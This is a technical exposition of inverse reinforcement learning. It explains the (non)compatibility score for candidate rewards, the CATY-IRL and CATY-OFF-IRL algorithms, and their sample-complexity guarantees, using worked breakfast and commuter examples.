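None of these rewards is in the feasible set, because none makes the muffin the best choice. But "cake by a whisker" scores 0.01 because it makes the muffin a very good choice, while "only cake" scores 1 because it makes the muffin worthless.

A reward that ranks cake first by a small margin and one that ranks soup first by a small margin recommend different actions but get the same score. This is right, because the demonstrations contain no evidence about cake versus soup. An expert whose second choice is cake and one whose second choice is soup will both eat the muffin every time.

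A reward with a low score can therefore still be far from the true one. In the 2024 version of the example, the true reward is 1 for the muffin, 0.99 for the cake and −1 for the soup. A candidate with the values 0.99, 1 and −1 scores 0.01, and so does one with the values 0.99, −1 and 1. Someone who plans with the first candidate eats cake and loses 0.01 under the true reward, while someone who plans with the second eats soup and loses 2.

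The word "compatible" already had a different meaning in IRL. *Compatible Reward Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Metelli, Pirotta and Restelli, 2017) uses the policy gradient, the rate at which the return changes as the policy's parameters change. This gradient must be zero at an optimal policy, so the algorithm constructs the rewards for which it is zero at the expert's policy. It then uses a second-order criterion to select the reward that most penalises deviations from that policy.

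The gradient condition is all-or-nothing and weaker than optimality. The gradient is linear in the reward, so if it vanishes for r, it also vanishes for −r. But a policy that is best under r is worst under −r, so the second-order criterion is needed to distinguish the two rewards. (Non)compatibility distinguishes them directly, because the expert's shortfall is zero under r and as large as any policy's under −r.

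### Thresholds and imperfect experts

Someone who wants a yes-or-no answer can choose a threshold Δ and accept every reward that scores at most Δ. Lazzati and colleagues call this decision the IRL classification problem. The accepted rewards form the set

R_Δ = { r : C(r) ≤ Δ }.

At Δ = 0 this is the feasible set. Raising Δ can only add rewards, and at Δ = 2H the set contains every reward. In the breakfast example, a threshold of 0.01 includes both "by a whisker" rewards, and a threshold of 1 also includes "only cake".

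For a positive Δ, R_Δ is also the feasible set of an expert whose return may be up to Δ below the best, so the learnability argument for such experts applies to it with U = Δ. Lazzati and colleagues describe the enlargement as a trade-off for a sample-efficient algorithm.

If the observer knows that the expert's shortfall lies somewhere between L and U, a reward can also fit badly by making the expert look too good. The 2025 paper therefore measures how far the shortfall lies outside that range:

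C^{L,U}(r) = min over x in [L, U] of | J*(r) − J^{π^E}(r) − x |.

The score is zero if the shortfall is between L and U, L minus the shortfall if it is below L, and the shortfall minus U if it is above U. Suppose we know that the muffin eater loses between 0.05 and 0.2. "Cake by a whisker" then scores 0.04 because its shortfall is only 0.01, and "only cake" scores 0.8 because its shortfall is 1. A reward that makes the muffin the best choice has a shortfall of zero, so it scores 0.05.

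Often nobody knows L and U precisely. Lazzati and colleagues suggest using a larger threshold in that case. A threshold of Δ accepts shortfalls from L − Δ to U + Δ, so raising Δ widens the accepted range at both ends.

### Why the score can be learned

In the impossibility proof, the reward θ = 1 is in the feasible set of expert 0 but not in that of expert j, who acts differently in one of the S states. If all starting states are equally likely, the reward's score differs between the two experts by only θ/S, or 0.000001 for a million states.

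This stability is general. The best achievable return J*(r) does not depend on the expert, so replacing an expert π by another expert π′ changes the score only through the expert's own return:

|C_π(r) − C_π′(r)| = |J^π(r) − J^π′(r)| ≤ Σ_h ‖d^π_h − d^π′_h‖₁.

The right-hand side is the sum of the absolute differences between the two occupancy measures. Lazzati and colleagues use this bound to show that policies with similar occupancy measures have similar returns under every reward. For experts 0 and j, the bound is 2/S.

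A standard identity makes the contrast with the feasible set clearer. The score equals

C(r) = Σ_h Σ_{s,a} d^{π^E}_h(s,a) × (V*_h(s) − Q*_h(s,a)),

where V* and Q* are the values under optimal behaviour. Each bracket is the loss from taking action a in state s and behaving optimally afterwards, and the factor in front is how often the expert does this. A reward is in the feasible set only if every term is zero, so a single bad action in a single rare state excludes it. In the score, the same action adds a loss in proportion to how often it happens.

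The learner can therefore use the method already described for imperfect experts to estimate the score without knowing what the expert does in every state. A threshold brings back a jump at C(r) = Δ, but a small error in the score can only misclassify rewards whose scores are close to Δ.

The same stability is a weakness when rare behaviour matters. Suppose a driver drives on when the road is clear and brakes when a child is on it, which happens once in 10,000 trips. A reward that always gives 1 for driving on and 0 for braking scores 0.0001. It passes a threshold of 0.01, although a car that maximised it would never brake. The feasible set excludes this reward, but to exclude it with the score, the observer would need a threshold below 0.0001 and estimates accurate enough to apply that threshold.

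### The scale of the reward

Multiplying a reward by a positive number α doesn't change which policies are better than which. It does change the score:

C(αr) = αC(r).

A reviewer of the 2024 paper objected that doubling a reward makes it score twice as badly, even though it still represents the same preferences.

Rescaling is a more serious problem for thresholds, because every reward passes any positive threshold once we shrink it enough. For example, "only cake" multiplied by 0.01 scores 0.01, which is as good as "cake by a whisker". In general, if all of a reward's values lie within Δ/(2H) of zero, then all returns lie within Δ/2 of zero, and no policy can fall short of the best one by more than Δ. Constant rewards pass even at Δ = 0, because every policy earns the same return.

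When the expert is imperfect, shrinking a reward can even give it a perfect score of zero. If we know that the muffin eater's true shortfall is between 0.05 and 0.2, "only cake" multiplied by 0.1 scores zero because it gives a shortfall of 0.1, which is within that range.

Lazzati and colleagues reply by distinguishing two uses of MDPs. In some problems, the agent receives an actual number from its environment, so a loss of 0.01 has a definite meaning. In others, the reward is just a mathematical way to represent preferences, and its scale is arbitrary. They place IRL in the first group but admit that the observer does not know the true reward's scale. They conclude that one should compare the scores of two rewards only after adjusting for their scales.

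This is a good answer to the reviewer's question about comparing two rewards, but it is less satisfying for classification, which applies one threshold to all candidates. Restricting the candidates helps there. If every candidate reward for the commuter measures trips in minutes, a threshold of two minutes has a clear meaning, and a reward that counts each minute as a hundredth of a minute is excluded. The definition of the classification problem allows this restriction because the observer chooses which set of rewards to classify.

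### Ratios and normalised rewards

Lazzati and colleagues also consider dividing the two returns instead of subtracting them:

F(r) = J^{π^E}(r) / J*(r).

This requires nonnegative rewards and a best return above zero. A higher value now means a better fit, up to a maximum of 1. "Cake by a whisker" gets 0.99 and "only cake" gets 0. Shrinking "only cake" no longer raises its score, because both returns shrink by the same factor.

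But adding a constant to a reward can now raise the ratio. Multiplying "only cake" by 0.01 and adding 0.99 to everything gives 0.99 for the muffin, 1 for the cake and 0.99 for the soup. The ratio rises from 0 to 0.99, although cake is still the only thing worth choosing. Unlike the ratio, the difference J* − J^{π^E} stays the same when a constant is added to the reward and falls when the reward is scaled down.

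Lazzati and colleagues show that no useful function of these two returns avoids both problems. Such a function f(J₁, J₂) would have to stay the same whenever we multiply both returns by the same positive number or add the same number to both. But these operations can turn any pair of returns in which the first is larger into any other such pair, so f must have the same value for all of them. It can therefore show which return is larger, but not by how much. The researchers prefer the difference because it is easier to analyse and more common in reinforcement learning.

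A third return gets around this result. The following normalisation is not part of their framework, but it is a natural candidate. Let J_min(r) be the lowest return of any policy, and divide the shortfall by the whole spread of returns:

N(r) = (J*(r) − J^{π^E}(r)) / (J*(r) − J_min(r)).

Adding a constant to the reward changes neither the numerator nor the denominator, and scaling the reward multiplies both by the same factor. N is 0 when the expert does as well as possible and 1 when the expert does as badly as possible.

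| Candidate | Muffin | Cake | Soup | Difference C | Ratio F | Normalised N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cake by a whisker | 0.99 | 1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Only cake | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Only cake, shrunk | 0 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.01 | 0 | 1 |
| Only cake, shrunk and raised | 0.99 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 1 |
| Constant | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | undefined |

Only N treats the three versions of "only cake" alike. N is undefined for constant rewards because they have no spread, so one has to exclude them separately. Computing J_min requires no new method, because the lowest return under r is the negative of the highest return under −r.

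However, N can be as unstable as the feasible set. Suppose there are S equally likely states and a reward that is 1 for a1 in one of them and 0 otherwise. The spread of returns is only 1/S, so N jumps from 0 to 1 if the expert switches from a1 to a2 in that state. If such rewards are among the candidates, the learner again has to check about S states. The learner could avoid this by rejecting all candidates with a spread below some fixed w. An error of κ in the estimated returns then causes an error of order κ/w in N, however many states there are. But this also rules out rewards that matter only in rare situations, such as a reward for braking when there is a child on the road.

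A simpler option is to rescale the reward's values so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1. That works for all the rewards in the table except the constant one. It fails when the reward also depends on something the expert can't influence. Suppose half of all days are sunny, and a reward gives 0.99 on sunny days whatever the expert eats, plus 0.01 for cake on any day. Its values already run from 0 to 1, so rescaling doesn't change them. The muffin eater's shortfall is 0.01, but N is 1.

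### Other experts and several environments

A different model of the expert can also give the reward's scale a meaning. In the entropy-regularised model, the expert maximises the expected reward plus the entropy of its choices, a measure of how random they are. Lazzati and colleagues define the score in this model as before, as the best achievable total minus the expert's total. In the breakfast example, a constant reward no longer gets a perfect score. Under that reward, the best policy picks each food a third of the time and gains an entropy of log 3, about 1.10. The muffin eater gains none, so the constant reward scores 1.10. "Cake by a whisker" scores about 0.87 and "only cake" about 1.55. Shrinking any of these rewards towards zero moves its score towards 1.10 rather than 0.

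If the observer has demonstrations of the same goals in several environments, Lazzati and colleagues suggest using each reward's highest score across them, so a reward scores low only if it fits all of them. For example, if the commuter switches to the widened side road, the score for the reward that represents liking the main road itself rises from 0 to 1. Similarly, if the driver who brakes for children is also observed in an environment that always starts with a child on the road, the reward for never braking scores 1 there.

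## Classifying candidate rewards: the CATY-IRL algorithm and its guarantees

In the IRL classification problem, an algorithm receives one candidate reward r and must decide whether C(r) ≤ Δ. This suits an engineer who already has a reward, perhaps written by hand or produced by another program, and wants to know whether it fits the expert's behaviour.

Someone who knew the environment and the expert's policy could compute C(r) directly. Lazzati and colleagues instead study the online setting, where the learner has a fixed set of demonstrations and must explore the environment. Their algorithm, CATY-IRL (short for "compatibility for IRL"), explores first and then classifies rewards without further access to the environment.

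### The algorithm step by step

The score is the difference between two returns, and CATY-IRL estimates each of them from its own dataset.

1. Explore the environment without any reward and record what happens.
2. Take a candidate r, add up its rewards along each demonstration, and average the totals. This gives Ĵ^E(r), an estimate of the expert's return.
3. Use the exploration data to plan for r. This gives Ĵ*(r), an estimate of the best achievable return.
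4. Subtract: Ĉ(r) = Ĵ*(r) − Ĵ^E(r).
5. Answer yes if Ĉ(r) is at most the threshold.

If the expert's shortfall lies between L and U instead of being zero, step 4 measures how far the difference falls outside that range. The other steps stay the same.

Suppose the learner tries each of the commuter's two roads 100 times and finds clear traffic 79 times on the main road and 52 times on the side road. In 100 demonstrations, the commuter takes the main road and meets clear traffic 81 times. The candidate reward gives 1 for clear traffic and 0.35 for the side road's view, so the commuter's average return under it is 0.81. Planning with the learner's samples gives an expected return of 0.79 for the main road and 0.35 + 0.52 = 0.87 for the side road, so the estimated score is 0.87 − 0.81 = 0.06. The true score is 0.05, and with a threshold of 0.1 the algorithm accepts the candidate on either score.

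The demonstrations also contain information about traffic on the main road, which could improve the estimate of 0.79, but CATY-IRL does not use it. Lazzati and colleagues say that mixing the two datasets would complicate the analysis for no significant advantage, although it might help in practice.

Exploration is the hardest step, because the data must serve for planning under rewards that may only arrive later. A learner with one particular reward in mind can neglect the parts of the environment where that reward is low. Reward-free exploration has to cover everything that a policy can reach with reasonable probability. One way to do this is to give the learner an artificial reward for novelty. In *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration*, Ridel and Cohen (2026) use

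1 / (c + N_h(s,a)),

where N_h(s,a) counts the earlier visits to action a in state s at stage h, and c is a constant. The artificial reward shrinks as the visits add up, which pushes the learner towards places it has rarely seen.

A single policy can in fact provide data for judging all the others. Ridel and Cohen show that there is a policy with occupancy measure d* such that, for every policy π,

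Σ_{h,s,a} d^π_h(s,a) / d*_h(s,a) ≤ SAH.

If a policy maximises the sum of the logarithms of its state visit probabilities, no other policy can spend much of its time in states that the first hardly visits. The learner can't compute this maximising policy without knowing the transitions, but the novelty rewards lead to a policy close to it.

### Moving the threshold

With probability at least 1 − δ, CATY-IRL estimates every candidate's score to within ε:

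P( sup_r |C(r) − Ĉ(r)| ≤ ε ) ≥ 1 − δ.

The guarantee covers all candidates at once, so a user can test any number of rewards on the same data and choose the threshold Δ afterwards. It bounds the error in each estimated score, but not the share of candidates classified correctly. A candidate is classified correctly whenever its true score is more than ε away from Δ. Candidates with scores closer to Δ may be misclassified, and the guarantee doesn't limit how many such candidates there are.

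Errors near the threshold matter most when Δ = 0. The commuter's original reward, with a view worth 0.1, has a true score of 0. On the data above, its estimated score is 0.79 − 0.81 = −0.02, so it passes. If the commuter had met clear traffic on 78 mornings instead of 81, the estimate would have been 0.01 and this correct reward would have failed.

The user can control the direction of such errors by applying a threshold η that differs from Δ. Write R̂_η for the candidates whose estimated score is at most η, by analogy with R_Δ for true scores. If all estimates are within ε, then

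R̂_{Δ−ε} ⊆ R_Δ ⊆ R̂_{Δ+ε}.

Lowering the threshold by ε therefore rules out false acceptances, and raising it by ε rules out false rejections. Each change can also cause more errors of the other kind, as the following table shows for Δ = 0.1 and ε = 0.02.

| Threshold applied | Highest true score that can pass | True scores up to this always pass |
|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
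| 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.10 |

For the feasible set, where Δ = 0, a threshold of ε accepts every feasible reward, and any other reward that passes has a true score of at most 2ε. A threshold of −ε would in theory accept only feasible rewards, but a feasible reward passes it only if the estimate is wrong by the full ε, so in practice almost nothing passes. CATY-IRL can therefore show that a reward is nearly feasible, but not that it is exactly feasible.

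### How many demonstrations

For a finite list of candidates, the number of demonstrations follows from Hoeffding's inequality. Take the average of n independent numbers that all lie in an interval of width w. The probability that it misses the expected value by more than t is at most

2 exp(−2nt²/w²).

Rewards lie between −1 and 1, so returns lie between −H and H and w = 2H. CATY-IRL allows half of ε and half of δ for the demonstrations and keeps the other halves for exploration. With t = ε/2, the bound for one candidate is 2 exp(−nε²/(8H²)). For k candidates, the probability that any of the k averages is off is at most k times as large. Requiring this to be at most δ/2 gives

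n ≥ (8H²/ε²) × ln(4k/δ).

The 2025 paper gives 2H²/ε² instead of 8H²/ε². The smaller value would be correct for rewards between 0 and 1, where returns span a range of width H, but the paper allows rewards as low as −1. The error changes the constant by a factor of four but not the order.

For the commuter, H = 2. By this formula, testing four candidates with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05 takes about 18,500 mornings, or fifty years. If all four rewards lie between 0 and 1, the smaller constant applies and about 4,600 mornings are enough. Hoeffding's inequality allows for the largest possible variation in returns, so the true requirement may be much lower. The number of mornings grows slowly with the number of candidates because k appears only inside the logarithm. Going from four candidates to four thousand roughly doubles the mornings needed.

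To cover every linear reward at once, the 2025 paper gives an order of

H³d log(1/δ) / ε²

demonstrations. In the tabular case, SA takes the place of d. The proof treats the rewards as a cube and applies Hoeffding's inequality at each corner. This works for tabular rewards, where every value can range freely from −1 to 1. It doesn't quite fit linear rewards, because the definition of a linear MDP limits the length of the weight vector θ_h, and a set of that shape has no such corners.

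The stated order is nevertheless safe, and a more direct argument, which neither paper gives, improves it by about a factor of H. Under a linear reward, the error in the expert's return is the sum over stages of ⟨θ_h, ψ̂_h − ψ_h⟩, where ψ_h is the expert's average feature vector and ψ̂_h is its estimate from the demonstrations. Feature vectors have length at most 1. With probability at least 1 − δ/2, the error ψ̂_h − ψ_h therefore has length at most

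(1 + √(2 ln(2H/δ))) / √n

at every stage, whatever the number of features. The weights have length at most √d, so the total error is at most H√d times this quantity. Setting it equal to ε/2 shows that an order of H²d log(H/δ)/ε² demonstrations is enough.

With H = 20, d = 50, δ = 0.05 and ε = 1, which is a fortieth of the range of possible returns, the direct argument requires about 1.7 million demonstrations to cover all linear rewards, whereas a list of ten candidates requires about 21,000. A guarantee that covers only the listed rewards is therefore more practical when the list is short and few demonstrations are available.

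If the expert is deterministic and the environment is tabular, Lazzati and colleagues point to a more refined estimator from the imitation literature. It reduces the factor H³SA to H^(3/2)S and adds some logarithmic factors to the exploration.

### How much exploration

In a linear MDP, CATY-IRL explores with the same routine by Wagenmaker and colleagues that served when the expert's policy was known. The number of episodes is of order

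H⁵d(d + log(1/δ)) / ε²,

which is also the same as before. The difference is that the learner no longer has to know the policy. In a tabular MDP, a different routine needs an order of

H³SA(S + log(1/δ)) / ε²

episodes. Neither bound depends on Δ, L or U.

Ignoring constants and logarithms, the leading term is H³S²A/ε² in the tabular bound and H⁵d²/ε² in the linear one. In an environment with A = 10 actions, a horizon of H = 20 and d = 50 features, the ratio of the tabular term to the linear term is S²/100,000. The two terms are equal at about 316 states, and at a million states the linear term is ten million times smaller.

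That comparison makes the linear bound look better than it is, because it omits the routine's second term, which is enormous with 50 features. The numbers below are for ε = 1 and a million states, including those for the older exploration routine.

| Exploration bound | Episodes | Tabular bound divided by this |
|---|---|---|
| Tabular, H³S²A/ε² | 8 × 10^16 | 1 |
| Linear, leading term H⁵d²/ε² | 8 × 10^9 | 10,000,000 |
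| Linear, omitted term d^(9/2)H⁶/ε | 2.8 × 10^15 | 28 |
| Linear, older routine H⁶d³/ε² | 8 × 10^12 | 10,000 |

The older of the two linear routines has the better guarantee here, and its bound is smaller than the tabular one when there are more than 10,000 states. These are all worst-case bounds, so they don't predict how long a real learner would take. But running even 8 × 10^9 episodes is possible only in a fast simulator.

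The first step could use other exploration routines. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) describes one for linear MDPs that needs only H batches and has a bound of order d²H⁵/ε². The learner changes its exploration policy only between batches. This would matter for a fleet of robots, where each change may require a new safety check.

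### Lower bounds

Lazzati et al. (2024) prove that, in the worst case, any algorithm needs at least on the order of H³SA(S + log(1/δ))/ε² exploration episodes to classify all tabular rewards. CATY-IRL matches this lower bound up to logarithmic factors.

The proof uses two families of environments. In both, the learner starts in a waiting state, can leave it at a stage of its choice, and then moves down a tree to one of about S leaves. There it takes one action and enters a state where it stays for the rest of the episode. Each episode therefore tests only one of about SAH combinations of leaf, action and stage.

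In the first family, each combination leads to a good or a bad final state with equal probability, except that one hidden combination may favour the good state by about ε/H. The learner collects rewards in the final state for a number of stages proportional to H, so this advantage changes the best return by 2ε. Detecting a bias of ε/H takes about (H²/ε²) × log(1/δ) attempts, and the learner has to examine all SAH combinations. Multiplying the two gives the term H³SA log(1/δ)/ε².

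The second family has about S final states instead of two. Each combination leads to all of them with nearly equal probability, but some are slightly more likely than others. The learner receives the reward only after exploring, and that reward may be higher in exactly the final states that one combination makes more likely. The learner must therefore know the whole pattern of probabilities for every combination. Each pattern has about S independent entries, so learning it takes about S × H²/ε² attempts. Learning the patterns for all SAH combinations takes about H³S²A/ε².

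The demonstrations do not help with this. In both families, the expert goes straight to a separate state and stays there, so the demonstrations contain no information about the tree.

The same construction yields a lower bound for reward-free exploration. The best previous bound was of order (H³SA/ε²) × (S/H + log(1/δ)), so the new one raises the S² term by a factor of H. The extra factor arises because transitions may differ at every stage, so the learner has to study each stage separately. In 2026, Ridel and Cohen proved the rate H³S²A/ε² again by extending the older construction in a similar way. The 2024 paper already had this rate, although Ridel and Cohen present theirs as the first tight lower bound for this setting.

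These results don't establish how many demonstrations a learner needs. Lazzati and colleagues (2024) also list the lack of a lower bound for linear MDPs as a limitation. They conjecture that the factor d² is unavoidable in this setting, because finding a good policy for a single known reward already requires it.

CATY-IRL attains the best rate without using the demonstrations while it explores, so one exploration dataset can serve many experts as well as many rewards. The 2024 paper generalizes this into a problem called objective-free exploration, in which the learner must collect data that suffice for any task in a given class. Ordinary reinforcement learning and IRL classification can share data in this way. Other candidate tasks the paper suggests are finding a policy whose return is as close as possible to a given number and imitating an expert from the states it visits, without its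 actions.

### Short lists of candidates

A tabular learner with only a few candidates can do better than reward-free exploration. It can explore once for each candidate, each time looking for that candidate's best policy. For k candidates, the 2025 paper gives an order of

H³SA × k log(k/δ) / ε²

episodes, and CATY-IRL chooses this method when k log(k/δ) is at most S + log(1/δ). The bound now grows in proportion to S instead of S². With ten candidates and a million states, its leading term is a hundred thousand times smaller than that of reward-free exploration, again ignoring logarithms. The guarantee then covers only the listed candidates, and an engineer who thinks of an eleventh has to explore again.

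Exploring separately for each candidate may be wasteful. Ridel and Cohen study reward-agnostic exploration, in which the reward comes from a known class whose size is at most polynomial in S, A and H. A single exploration run of order H³SA/ε² + H⁴S²A/ε episodes, up to logarithmic factors, is then enough for every reward in the class. Their guarantee is for a near-optimal policy, while CATY-IRL needs the optimal return. A learner who has the list of candidates in advance can estimate this return by running each candidate's policy for on the order of H² log(k/δ)/ε² more episodes and averaging the returns.

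The second term limits the benefit because it is smaller than the first only when ε is below 1/(HS), which is 5 × 10^-8 for a million states and H = 20. When ε is above 1/H, the second term alone exceeds the whole bound for reward-free exploration. The improvement helps in small environments when high accuracy is required, but it doesn't make a large state space manageable.

In linear MDPs, a short list of candidate rewards does not reduce the required exploration as much. Wagenmaker and colleagues showed that exploring for all rewards is no harder there than exploring for one, so the learner gets a guarantee for all rewards without extra exploration.

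### Beyond linear MDPs

The algorithm itself doesn't use linearity. Lazzati and colleagues state two conditions under which it works in any class of environments:

- some exploration routine estimates the optimal return J*(r) to within ε/2, for all rewards at once, with a reasonably small number of episodes;
- averaging over the demonstrations estimates the expert's return to within ε/2, again for all rewards at once, with a number of demonstrations that is at most polynomial in the dimensions of the problem.

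The second condition can require many demonstrations in linear mixture MDPs. Every state can have its own reward, so estimating the expert's return under all rewards at once means estimating how often the expert visits each state. This takes on the order of S demonstrations if the expert visits all states equally often. Restricting the candidate rewards solves this problem. For a finite list, Hoeffding's inequality shows that the second condition holds in every environment.

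For the first condition, the most useful recent work uses kernels. A kernel is a function that measures the similarity of two state-action pairs, and it acts like an inner product of feature vectors that may have infinitely many entries. In *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity in Reward-Free Kernel-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Kayal, Vakili and colleagues (2025) assume that the probability of reaching any given next state is a smooth function of the current state and action, with smoothness defined by the kernel. If the learner can query any state and action, their algorithm always picks the pair where its predictions are most uncertain. A second version uses a forward model and needs about H times as many samples. Once the reward is given, the planning step works backwards from the last stage, using kernel regression to predict future rewards.

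The number of episodes depends on how smooth the environment is. For the Matérn kernels, a standard family with a smoothness parameter ν, it is of order

H × (H³/ε)^(2 + m/ν),

up to logarithmic factors, where m is the number of coordinates that describe a state and an action. As the environment becomes smoother, the exponent approaches the usual 2. In twelve dimensions with ν = 2.5, however, it is 6.8, so halving ε multiplies the number of episodes by about 110. This is not a weakness of the algorithm. A known lower bound for H = 1 has the same dependence on ε.

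This routine is enough to run CATY-IRL with a guarantee on a finite list of candidates, because the learner can measure the returned policies as described above. The demonstrations could even cover infinitely many smooth rewards. If the kernel assigns each pair a similarity of at most 1 to itself, and the candidates have norm at most B in the kernel's function space, the direct argument for linear rewards still holds with B in place of √d. On the order of H²B² log(H/δ)/ε² demonstrations are then enough, even though the feature vectors are infinitely long.

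However, the survey *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that with kernels, the effective number of features depends on where the data lie, so it may differ between exploration and planning. The survey describes the interplay between the two as "not fully resolved".

A learner can also settle for comparing the expert only with policies in a chosen class Π. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) takes this approach. Its algorithm generalises earlier reward-free methods and can handle large state spaces, because it defines both reachability and success relative to the class. The best return in the class would then replace J*(r) in the score. This can only lower the score, so the risk is accepting a reward that should be rejected. At the extreme, if the commuter's class contains only "always take the main road", every reward gets a perfect score. The class must include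 the better policies that would reveal a bad candidate.

Some practical methods, such as forward-backward representations, do a similar job without such guarantees. These representations are learned features that describe, for every reward, how often its optimal policy visits each state-action pair. According to *A Reward-Free Viewpoint on Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026), researchers have tested them on discrete and continuous control and extended them to imitation learning. They could be used for the planning step of CATY-IRL, but without a bound on the error in J*(r), the accuracy of the resulting score would be unknown.

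### Wrong models and missing candidates

The guarantee for linear MDPs assumes that the learner has the features in which the transitions are linear. If it doesn't, the environment is called a low-rank MDP, and the routine by Wagenmaker and colleagues no longer applies. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* cites earlier work that can find the best policy of any given class in low-rank MDPs. This could help test candidates one by one, but their scores would be relative to that class.

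Slightly wrong features cause a different problem. Suppose the true environment differs from some linear MDP by at most ζ in the probability of any event at the next stage, for every state and action. The optimal returns of the two environments can then differ by up to ζH(H − 1). For ζ = 0.01 and H = 20, this is 3.8, while returns range from −20 to 20. More exploration doesn't reduce this difference, and fitting a linear model to data from the true environment may add further errors.

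This error affects only one of the score's two terms, the best achievable return. The other term, the average return over the demonstrations, doesn't involve a model of the transitions, so it remains correct. If the linear model makes the best achievable return look too low, the score is too low by the same amount, and bad candidates can pass. True scores are never negative, so when the assumptions hold, the probability that any candidate's estimate falls below −ε is at most δ. An estimate that low is therefore a reason to suspect the linear model.

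CATY-IRL also doesn't specify how to choose the candidate rewards. With d = 50 and H = 20, a linear reward has 1,000 weights, and trying ten values for each would produce 10^1000 candidates. A program could instead start from one reward and repeatedly adjust it to lower the score. The score is convex in the reward, because it is the maximum of many linear functions minus another linear function, so this search would not get stuck in a local minimum that isn't global. But it may well end at the all-zero reward, which has a perfect score and is useless. A search for an informative reward needs an additional requirement that excludes such solutions, and the classification problem doesn't include one.

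Empirical validation is outside the scope of the 2024 paper, and the 2025 version lists only theoretical contributions. Lazzati and colleagues stress that CATY-IRL is practical to implement because it handles one reward at a time and, in linear MDPs, uses a computationally efficient exploration routine. But neither paper reports running it on any environment, so there is no evidence yet of how many episodes it needs in environments easier than the worst case.

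## Fixed datasets and unvisited parts of the environment

CATY-IRL has to explore the environment before it can classify rewards, and exploration is not always feasible. A learner that tries out manoeuvres in a real helicopter may crash it. In the offline setting, the learner has only recordings and cannot collect more.

One dataset holds the expert's demonstrations, and the other holds trajectories from the same environment under a behavioural policy π^b, which the learner uses to estimate the transitions. The second dataset matters because if the expert always takes the same action in a given state, the demonstrations don't show where the other actions lead. But π^b may also never take some actions, and its trajectories contain no information about those.

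### Infinite data without an answer

Lazzati and colleagues prove that the score C(r) cannot be learned in this setting, even from infinitely many trajectories. Their proof uses two environments, each with a horizon of 2. In both, action a1 leads from the starting state s_0 to s_1, but action a2 leads to s_1 in one and to s_2 in the other. The expert and the behavioural policy always play a1.

A reward of 1 in s_0 and s_2 and 0 in s_1 gives the expert a return of 1. If a2 leads to s_1, no policy does better, so the score is 0. If a2 leads to s_2, a policy can collect 2, so the score is 1. Both environments produce the same data, so the learner must give the same answer in both, and any answer is wrong by at least 0.5 in one of them.

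The error can be much larger with a longer horizon. If the agent stays in s_1 or s_2 for the rest of the episode, the two scores are 0 and H − 1. The feasible set is no easier to learn, because this reward belongs to it in only one of the two environments.

### Best and worst scores

What the learner can still do is work out the range of possible scores. Let Z be the set of state-action-stage combinations that π^b visits with positive probability. Infinite data would reveal the transitions p on Z and nothing about them elsewhere. Lazzati and colleagues therefore consider every transition model p' that agrees with p on Z, and define

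C^b(r) = min over p' of C_{p'}(r) and C^w(r) = max over p' of C_{p'}(r),

where C_{p'}(r) is the score that r would have if p' were the true transition model. They call these the best and worst (non)compatibility. "Best" means best for the candidate reward, so it is the lower of the two.

Suppose neither dataset contains a drive on the commuter's side road, and the observer knows only that the road leads to clear traffic or to a jam. The chance of clear traffic could then be anything from 0 to 1. That chance doesn't affect the commuter's return on the main road, so only the best achievable return is uncertain.

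| Candidate | Main road | Side road | Clear | Jam | Best score | True score | Worst score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likes the main road for itself | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wants clear traffic only | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Also enjoys the view | 0 | 0.1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Enjoys the view a lot | 0 | 0.35 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.55 |
| Lives for the view | 0 | 0.9 | 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 1.1 |

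With a threshold of 0.05, the first reward passes on both scores, so it is compatible no matter what the side road is like. The last one fails on both, because a view worth 0.9 exceeds the main road's return of 0.8 even if the side road is always jammed. The other three pass on the best score and fail on the worst, so the data cannot determine whether they are compatible.

A learner needs less data to reject a reward with certainty than to accept it with certainty. It can reject the reward once it finds one policy that beats the expert by more than the threshold, whatever the unseen transitions are, but to accept the reward it has to show that no policy could beat the expert by that much, including policies that use untried actions.

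The true transition model is one of the models p', so C^b(r) ≤ C(r) ≤ C^w(r). Scores are never negative. If the worst score is 0, the true score must therefore be 0, and if the true score is 0, so is the best one. Writing R^w and R^b for the rewards whose worst and best scores are 0, we get

R^w ⊆ R ⊆ R^b,

where R is the feasible set. The 2025 paper prints this the other way round in one place, but the table shows that this is a slip. The reward "also enjoys the view" is in R and not in R^w, and "enjoys the view a lot" is in R^b and not in R.

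Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024), in *Offline Inverse RL*, call R^w the sub-feasible set and R^b the super-feasible set, and show that no larger subset or smaller superset of the feasible set is learnable from the same data.

### The offline algorithm

CATY-OFF-IRL, the offline counterpart of CATY-IRL, estimates both scores for a tabular MDP. Given a candidate reward r, it works as follows.

1. Estimate the expert's return from the demonstrations, as CATY-IRL does.
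2. List the combinations (s, a, h) that occur in the behavioural data. This is the estimate of Z.
3. For each combination on the list, estimate the transition probabilities from the observed frequencies.
4. Compute the highest and lowest values that the best achievable return could have.
5. Subtract the expert's estimated return from both, and compare each result with the threshold.

Step 4 uses extended value iteration, a method that Auer, Jaksch and Ortner published in 2008. It works backwards from the last stage, as ordinary planning does, but keeps an upper and a lower value for every state. For a combination on the list, the upper value is

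Q^M_h(s,a) = r_h(s,a) + Σ_{s'} p̂_h(s'|s,a) V^M_{h+1}(s'),

and for any other combination it is

Q^M_h(s,a) = r_h(s,a) + max_{s'} V^M_{h+1}(s').

An unseen action thus leads to the most valuable state. The lower value uses the minimum instead, so the unseen action leads to the least valuable state. The whole computation takes on the order of HS²A steps per reward.

The best and worst scores also apply to an imperfect expert. If the commuter's permitted shortfall is between 0.05 and 0.2, and the reward "also enjoys the view" implies a shortfall anywhere from 0 to 0.3, then that reward's best score is 0, because the two ranges overlap. Its worst score is 0.1, because a shortfall of 0.3 exceeds the permitted maximum by 0.1.

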